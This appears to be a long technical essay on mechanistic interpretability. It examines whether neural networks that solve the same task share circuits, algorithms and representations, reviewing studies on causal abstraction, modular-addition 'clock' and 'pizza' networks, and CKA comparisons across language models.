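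They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A reading was consistent if computing with the neurons and then translating into gates gave the same result as translating first and then computing with the gates. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each. When they started from only two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to locate the algorithms in the network, all of which passed every causal test.

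As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The raw counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produced another valid circuit. But keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

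Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a subgraph that performs indirect object identification by itself, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both subgraphs were 100% accurate. One had 1,158 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and the other had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that each discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms in the model.

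The results leave some doubt about how independent these mechanisms are. Removing the smaller subgraph from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though about 93% of the larger subgraph's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both subgraphs, or the larger subgraph works only when most of the network is switched off. In the second case, the search may have assembled a route that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

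Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, conclude that circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using groups of words that differed in how common they were in the training text. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same group of words shared, on average, only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. For circuits from different groups, the average was 36.6%.

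Connections found for only one group of words looked specialised, but they improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect different mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so the method can find real differences when they exist.

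Alternative circuits don't necessarily agree in function, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the argument of Méloux and colleagues and reports that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers have to test for functional agreement in each case.

Smaller parts of a network show the same ambiguity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only who the main character is. The models then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and the smallest that reversed the model's preference had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

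For 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed the preference. These were mostly questions where the model had been less sure of its original answer. The three models respond similarly to the same kind of intervention, but they differ in how many neurons it takes and in whether particular neurons are essential. This is a pilot study with at most 11 questions per model.

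Yavuz also shows how much the choice of intervention matters. In another experiment, on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced Qwen3-0.6B's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the same neurons' activations with those from *other* questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The answer evidently depends on a signal from these neurons that is nearly the same for every question. Finding matching neurons of this kind in two models would therefore not show that the models look up capitals in the same way.

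### What it means to share a circuit

If two networks each have 85 valid circuits for a task, there are 7,225 pairs to compare. Finding a match among them is weak evidence that the networks work alike, and a mismatch between one extracted pair is weak evidence that they differ. A claim that two networks share "the" circuit for a task is incomplete unless it specifies which circuits researchers compared and how they found them.

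Repeated extraction from the same network gives a baseline for such comparisons, as it does for SAEs. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most extractions, which would also produce a more stable circuit to compare across models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a model needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and how it will respond to interventions, even if other explanations do so equally well. People who want to know what really happens inside the model need stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

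The pragmatic view is enough for many uses of a shared circuit, but it has to apply to both models. Someone who has explained IOI in one model can use the explanation to predict which interventions will change the answer in another, including on unusual inputs, and then carry them out. In the AND example, a researcher who had studied only network A would predict that removing B's ReLU neuron changes the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0. The output stays at 1, so this one intervention shows that the explanation doesn't transfer.

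## Matching algorithms

Two networks run the same algorithm if one description of a procedure fits both, even if each carries it out with different neurons, features or circuits. Whether such a description exists depends on how much detail it must include. "Returns the correct answer" fits every network that solves the task, while a list of every multiplication fits only one. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, describes the same two extremes for computer programs, where either every program is its own algorithm or all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm.

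The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Two networks that solve the same task match at the first level, even if they were trained from different random seeds and so differ at the third. Algorithms belong to the middle level, where descriptions can be more or less detailed. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the same training program can be correctly described as "stochastic gradient descent", "Adam" or "Adam with this learning rate".

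### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Mathematicians have the same difficulty with Euclid's algorithm, one of the oldest, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 45, the usual version divides 45 by 12 and keeps the remainder, 9. It then divides 12 by 9, which leaves 3, and stops because 3 divides 9. Euclid's own version uses only subtraction. It takes 12 from 45 three times to reach 9, then 9 from 12 to reach 3, and continues until both numbers are 3. A third version uses the distance to the *nearest* multiple of the smaller number. Since 45 is 3 away from 48, it gets 3 in the first step without computing 9.

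Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, point out that people call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", although competent people could disagree about whether they are the same. Describing the algorithms in more detail doesn't settle the disagreement. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions become the same program.

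Blass and colleagues argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One reason is that whether two programs count as the same depends on the purpose. A difference in memory use may be decisive on a phone and irrelevant on a large computer, while a mathematician who needs the algorithm for a proof cares mainly about the idea behind it. Another reason is that small differences add up. Quicksort sorts a list by first picking one element to divide the list around. Some versions pick the median of three elements, and few people would call it a new algorithm if they used five instead. But if the number keeps growing until it includes the whole list, finding the median is almost as hard as sorting the list.

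The same applies to networks. Someone who wants to edit a network's intermediate results has to treat the third version of Euclid's algorithm as different, because a network that used it would contain no 9 to edit. But all three versions can count as one algorithm for someone who only wants to know why the network's answers are correct.

### Causal abstraction

Once a researcher has chosen a level of detail and written down a candidate algorithm, causal abstraction offers a way to test whether a network carries it out. The researcher treats both the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as systems of variables that affect one another. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions, which set variables to chosen values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

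$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. In the stricter "constructive" version, each variable of the algorithm also has its own group of neurons. Without this condition, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

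Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that receives four numbers, which can be 0 or 1 here. The algorithm has two steps. It checks whether the first two numbers are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if both checks gave the same result. The first layer of the network has four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

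The first two neurons are both zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the researcher aligns them with the first check, and the other two with the second.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching on the neurons for one variable and compares the result with the algorithm's prediction. In the last row of the table, the network runs on the first input, but the activations of its first two neurons come from the second input.

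| Run | First pair | Second pair | Neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Equal | Different | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 0) | Different | Equal | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| First input, with two neurons replaced | Different | Different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" for the last run because both pairs now count as different. The network also outputs "yes", even though both original inputs produced "no".

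A second network could solve the same task on all 16 inputs by counting the ones and answering "yes" if the count is even. But if one neuron holds the count, replacing its value of 3 (from the first input) with 1 (from the second) leaves the answer at "no", because 1 is also odd. The two networks therefore compute the same function with different algorithms.

A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which it gives the answer the algorithm predicts. By this standard, two networks share an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test in both. An algorithm without intermediate steps would pass in every network that gives correct answers, so a positive result is evidence only for the intermediate steps that were tested.

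### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Because features usually lie across neurons, researchers seldom align variables with single neurons. In distributed alignment search, they first train a rotation of the activation space so that each variable gets its own coordinates. But the definition of causal abstraction would allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if researchers use this freedom. If a network solves a task, *every* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of it, provided that four other conditions hold:

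- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Different inputs produce different activations, so the map can assign the algorithm's variables the correct values for each input. After an intervention, it can supply an activation vector that leads to the required output. Any two networks that meet the conditions would then share every algorithm for the task. The theorem doesn't apply to the counting network because its one neuron has the value 3 for both (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1), which violates the second condition. If the network also stored copies of its inputs, the theorem could apply, and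 a sufficiently flexible map would match the two equality checks to a network that only counts.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found such maps even for networks that can't do the task. For indirect object identification, they tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, it fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly. On the four-part equality task, such maps reached over 80% accuracy with a random network. In the trained network, the equality checks were easy to find with rotations in early layers but not in the third. Using nonlinear maps removed this difference.

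One reply is to permit only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model of the experiment, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only late in training, at roughly the same time as the model learned the task, so they distinguish trained from untrained networks. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues also saw linear maps score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

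A second reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues also think that researchers should study these questions through generalization and prediction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Ordinary test data would not have revealed this, since the maps for random networks did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. Requiring generalization seems the better reply, because people want an explanation so they can predict what a network will do in new cases, and a lookup table can't do that. To be convincing, a map would have to succeed on new names in the trained network and fail on them in a random one.

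### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Both tests so far need a candidate algorithm, which nobody has for most tasks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closer means easier to convert by a linear map. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the two are equally close on average and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

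Researchers tested the congruity score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, turned them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore partly reflects how finely one divides algorithms, since a strict standard would count six here and a looser one would count two.

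On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva take this gap as a sign that the method detects the circuit differences reported in earlier studies. The gap could also arise because models in the same family share their design and training data, which may make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. The variants are another weak point, because if a network contains several circuits for the task, altering everything outside one of them may damage another.

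Sun and Toneva's test compares what they call "interpretations", which always depend on a chosen level of abstraction. They avoid the word "algorithm" because they found that defining sameness independently of any level of abstraction leads to pathological results.

### Networks that learn group operations

The choice of level has strongly affected the study of small networks trained on algebra. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Examples are the hours on a clock face, combined by addition, and the ways to shuffle five cards, combined by doing one shuffle after another. Each network receives two elements of a group, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the result of combining them, $ab$.

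Chughtai and colleagues described a general algorithm for this. The network turns each element into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements:

$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. If $c$ is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which gives the largest possible trace. Most groups have several such systems of matrices, called representations, and networks trained from different seeds used different ones. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share an algorithm but not the features it works with, so interpreting one network isn't enough to understand the others.

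Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for shuffles of five and six cards and came to different conclusions, finding circuits built on cosets. A coset is a set of elements that are equivalent under a smaller group inside the group, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to the third position. A network can compute where the first card ends up from where the first shuffle puts it and where the second shuffle moves it from there. Doing this for every card gives the combined shuffle.

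The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A shuffle can be represented as a matrix with a 1 in row $j$, column $i$ if the shuffle moves card $i$ to position $j$, and zeros elsewhere. Each entry is then 1 if the shuffle belongs to a particular coset and 0 if it doesn't, and multiplying two of these matrices carries out the card-by-card reasoning above. For this representation, "multiplies matrices" and "combines cosets" describe the same calculation. The accounts can still differ on which steps a trained network performs, and researchers can test that. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later looked for a single account that they could verify.

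### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied group operation is modular addition, which gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. Here each representation is a rotation at some frequency $f$. At frequency 1, the network places the number $a$ on a circle, at an angle of $\theta_a = 2\pi a/n$, so its embedding is

$$\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a).$$

In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described two ways to continue, which they called the clock and the pizza. The clock, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles:

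$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{clock}} = \big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b), \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big).$$

The pizza takes the midpoint between the two embeddings:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{pizza}} = \tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}, \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big).$$

With $n = 12$, each number is 30° from the next, as on a clock face. To add 3 and 4, the clock procedure adds 90° and 120° and gets 210°, which is the position of 7. The pizza procedure finds the midpoint of the two positions, which lies at 105°, and later steps double this angle to get 210°. Adding 0 and 7 also has to give 7:

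| Sum | Clock: angle | Clock: length | Pizza: angle | Pizza: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 210° | 1 | 105° | 0.97 |
| 0 + 7 | 210° | 1 | 285° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 240° | 1 | None | 0 |

Doubling 285° gives 570°, which is again 210° after subtracting a full turn. But the midpoint is now close to the centre of the circle, so the signal for 7 is weaker. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, as it is for 2 and 8, so the procedure can't distinguish the two sums. In practice, networks use several frequencies, so two numbers that nearly cancel at one frequency may not cancel at another.

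An interchange intervention would distinguish the two procedures. If a researcher ran a network on 3 + 4 but replaced $\mathbf{h}$ with its value from 0 + 7, nothing would change in a clock network, because $\mathbf{h}$ is identical for both sums, but in a pizza network the score for 7 should drop.

Zhong and colleagues used one network design and varied its attention. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Zhong's group associated clocks with ordinary, learned attention and pizzas with attention fixed to weigh both numbers equally, and also found both procedures within a single network. To classify a network, they measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, as a share of its total variation. The share is low in a pizza because the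 score depends mostly on the difference. They reported 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for a clock network, and called anything below 0.6 a pizza.

### One algorithm for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to the coset 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 in both cosets.

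This works because 91 is 7 times 13, but networks learn modular addition just as well when $n$ is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. For example, a neuron's response to a number $a$ might be $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/n)$. If $n = 66$, the response reaches its maximum of 1 at every multiple of 6, and these multiples form an exact coset. If $n = 67$, the response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and it continues to decline slowly over the next multiples of 6. These numbers form an approximate coset because the neuron's responses to them are similar but not identical.

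Each frequency thus narrows down the possible answers, and the network adds the evidence from all of them. In their model, the score of candidate $k$ is

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}\right),$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the network's frequencies. The right answer scores $m$, the maximum, because every cosine is 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with random frequencies, it beats every other candidate by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

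$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With a margin of a tenth of the maximum ($\delta = 0.1$) and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for an $n$ a hundred times larger. Earlier studies of networks with learned embeddings found three to seven frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

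They trained networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and found that neurons in the first layer nearly always respond to a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in $a$ and one in $b$. Replacing the neurons with such sums usually left accuracy unchanged. For $n = 66$, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies, as one would expect if they approximate the theorem.

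The abstract algorithm is loose, though. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron of this form fires only on an approximate coset, so the rest of the description follows almost automatically from the waves. They compare the algorithm to a standard way of searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Under that comparison, the clock and the pizza could be different circuits. Simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough to describe the networks without attention, but in deeper transformers some neurons after the first layer also depend directly on $a+b$.

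Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and examined the shape the neurons' inputs trace over all pairs of numbers. The clock procedure would produce a circle, since every value has length one, while the pizza procedure would produce a filled disc, since midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. Both networks had the disc, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Neurons in both also fired most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the pizza procedure. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks.

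A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of combined had a different shape, a torus in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as universality too, because adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc. But that map loses information, so it shows only that the disc can be derived from the torus, which is weaker than a match. Several of the researchers also worked on the first paper, so the second is not an independent confirmation.

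The older distinction is still in use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the training rule affects what networks learn, applies Zhong and colleagues' measure to its own modular-addition networks and gets 0.976 to 0.990, well inside the clock range. These values don't establish whether the networks add angles internally, because the measure is computed only from their output scores. The original clock network's value of 0.85 allows for some dependence on the difference between the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report such dependence, so the distinction may be one of degree.

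The verdict on Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of network depends on which of these descriptions one compares:

| What the description covers | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| The answers | Same |
| The general strategy of combining several frequencies | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the network combines the two embeddings | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
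| How the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$ | Different, at least in degree |

Only the third row contains a factual dispute. The other rows can all be true of the same networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reached their conclusion from the same trained weights that Zhong and colleagues had published. Which row matters depends on what someone wants to predict. The general strategy explains why either network can add, but only the dependence on $a-b$ shows which pairs of numbers a network will be least certain about.

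## Whether agreement at one level implies agreement at another

Activations are much easier to compare than circuits or algorithms, so it would be useful to infer how similarly two networks compute from how similar their representations are. This inference is valid only if agreement in representations implies agreement in computation.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang tested this on 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, covering mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and commonsense completion (HellaSwag). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of every problem, then averaged CKA over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

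Models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. If similarity came from a shared and correct picture of the world, one would expect models to be more alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang attribute the result to models spreading their attention more evenly over hard problems, so that they all average the text in much the same way.

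Similarity also dropped late in the network. For each model, the researchers found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and treated it as the point of decision. CKA fell from 0.875 before this layer to 0.274 after it.

Finally, a probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations also predicted another model's correctness, with 66% accuracy. But removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. The researchers conclude that models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. If they are right, explanations of early layers should carry over to other models, but explanations of late layers probably won't. A later paper, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), cites these figures as evidence that models diverge in "inferential computation".

 

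### Which of these results hold up

The effect of difficulty depends on the benchmark. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 for commonsense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average about 0.02, far below the gap of 0.067 for all problems together, so part of the overall gap may come from the hard and easy problems containing different mixtures of benchmarks. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation afterwards. Their explanation for the other benchmarks is also weak in one respect, because attention can spread further over a longer text, so problem length might produce the same correlation.

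The chance level of standard CKA is also a concern, because these layers have far more neurons than there are problems in each group. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two unrelated layers of $p$ neurons each and $N$ inputs, it comes to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+N+1}.$$

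With 3,000 neurons and 200 problems, this chance level is 0.94, higher than the scores for both hard and easy problems. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 3,000 directions, so the true chance level is probably much lower, but Usama and Chang don't report it. Their safeguard, centring the activations, doesn't help because standard CKA already does it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to language models' representations raised standard CKA but not a debiased version.

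But this inflation affects sets of 201 and 224 problems almost equally, so it doesn't easily explain the gap. The overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584), and its chance level is at most about 0.05. So models probably represent hard science problems more similarly than easy ones, even if the exact CKA values are unreliable.

The late drop is harder to believe. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which they don't reconcile with the figure of 0.274. They took all the activations before the model began writing its answer, so even a real drop wouldn't show that models diverge while working through a problem. The drop is therefore weak evidence for a sharp boundary between explanations that transfer and explanations that don't.

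The probe's 66% accuracy is only about three points above the 62.9% it would score by always guessing the more common outcome. Some benchmarks are easier than others, so the probe could gain those three points by recognising which benchmark a problem came from. The models also differ in width, and the researchers don't mention a map between them, so it is unclear how one model's probe was applied to another.

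The 1.5% figure is based on only five problems, the ones that all 14 models solved. If the test included all 14 models, this is about one changed answer out of 70. The 5.5% figure is better supported, with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, but there is no comparison with removing random directions. A model also doesn't need to estimate its own correctness to answer a question, so removing that estimate should have little effect even if the models use everything else they share.

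Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture, because CKA was higher between untrained models than between trained ones. But training could replace one kind of similarity with another. For example, untrained models might all group texts by length, while trained models might all group them by topic.

High CKA is poor evidence that two models share reasoning. CKA between two models was higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The stronger claim that the models reason differently would require comparing the effects of corresponding interventions in each model.

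### The same outputs from different representations

There is also a mathematical reason not to infer one level from the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks with no activation function, which compute $W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$. As with word embeddings, an invertible matrix $Q$ can transform the hidden activations without changing the output, if $W_1$ becomes $QW_1$ and $W_2$ becomes $W_2Q^{-1}$.

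Suppose $Q$ divides the first hidden neuron's activation by ten and multiplies the second's by ten:

| Input | Original activations | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (0.3, 10) |
| Cat | (3, −1) | (0.3, −10) |
| Car | (−3, 1) | (−0.3, 10) |

The dog was originally closest to the cat, at a distance of 2. Now it is closest to the car, at a distance of 0.6, although the network gives exactly the same outputs. Input directions that the task doesn't need allow even more freedom. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every training image.

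Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers and give different answers. If someone swaps the output weights for "cat" and "car", the hidden layer doesn't change, but the network now gives wrong answers for both.

Ordinary training may never produce these constructed examples. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version in normally trained networks. One network learned to output two properties of its input, an easy one that depends linearly on the input and a hard one that doesn't. It got both right on new data, yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. By RSA, this network looked very similar to networks trained on the easy property alone and very different from those trained on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less like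 each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. One reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, and no linear map connects the resulting representations.

### Why training may still produce agreement

In the example with the dog, cat and car, the new network is fragile. To recover the first neuron's original value, the output weights must multiply its activation by ten, which also multiplies any error in it. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks least sensitive to random changes in their weights all have the same hidden geometry, up to rotation. Resistance to input noise and good performance on new data don't guarantee a shared geometry.

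Ziyin and Chuang (2025) reach a similar result for training in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. In their linear model, most of the best solutions have different geometries, but those favoured by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, agree up to rotation and scale, even between networks of different widths and depths. The proof approximates training with a process that penalises large gradients, and it requires the prediction errors to be independent of the input. Still, it shows that training could make networks agree even when the task allows many other representations.

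Identical outputs do constrain a language model's last layer. The model assigns each possible next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation vector for text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the token's output vector. If two models always give the same probabilities, the differences between token scores must also be the same:

$$f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)^{\top}\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

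With enough tokens whose output vectors point in different directions, one can solve these equations for $f(x)$ as a linear function of $f'(x)$. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that *nearly* identical probabilities don't guarantee this linear relationship. It constructs two models that both put almost all the probability on the same token. The difference between their outputs can be as small as one likes, yet no linear map connects their final activations. Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so the guarantee for identical outputs doesn't cover them.

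### Features that the network doesn't compute with

Even a perfect match between two networks' features may be weak evidence that they compute the same way. An Alignment Forum post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the activations, from features of the model, which the model's later layers use.

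One of its examples is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives $x^2$. Training an SAE on the ten activations doesn't particularly favor that direction, because the direction's importance comes from the next layer's weights. Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. If two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, so will the activations, even if the model doesn't use the relationship between them.

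Two networks trained on similar data can inherit the same unused patterns, so their SAEs could have matching latents that neither network uses. This is a problem for claims of universality. Two networks could also have identical activations for coloured shapes while one reads colour and shape separately and the other responds to whole combinations such as "blue square". They might behave alike on familiar shapes and differ on a new one.

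Such latents can still be useful. If a model treats all blue squares alike, a researcher can test that case once instead of every picture. But a matching latent doesn't show that the computation has a matching step. The post suggests looking for features using information from several layers or from the weights.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the steps in such an argument: researchers have to show that the network uses the information it represents, then what a component does with it, and then how the components depend on one another. Removing a component often can't establish even the first step, because other parts may compensate. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to it recover. Later layers of a language model can also make up for missing attention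 heads, so the model may have used what Usama and Chang removed, despite the low flip rates in their test.

### Implications between levels

Some implications hold under extra conditions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two representations are equally good for reconstructing the input, they are equally useful for any task determined by that input. This result covers what could be computed from the representations, which may differ from what either network computes. Sun and Toneva derive limits on how much two models' interpretations can differ given the similarity of their representations, but these limits depend on how much of the circuit the representations preserve. Coarse agreement also doesn't guarantee fine agreement. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports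 that language models share a broad geometry but agree much less on distances among close neighbours.

In the table, "yes" assumes an exact match at the first level.

| Match in | Implies match in | Holds? | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Geometry | Yes | Every neuron has a partner and unit variance |
| Geometry | Neurons | No | One network's neurons are sums and differences of the other's |
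| Geometry | Linear content | Yes | A rotation is a linear map |
| Linear content | Geometry | No | Dog, cat and car before and after $Q$ |
| Geometry | SAE latents | No | Two SAEs of the same Pythia layer shared 42% of their latents |
| Relations between features | What a linear probe can read | No | Number embeddings with the same periodic peak, where only one reveals the last digit |
| Features | Circuits | No | The two networks that compute AND |
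| Circuits, including causal effects | Algorithm | Yes | Only for the inputs and interventions tested |
| Algorithm | Circuits | No | Induction in a transformer and in Mamba |
| One hidden layer | Outputs | No | Swapped output weights for "cat" and "car" |
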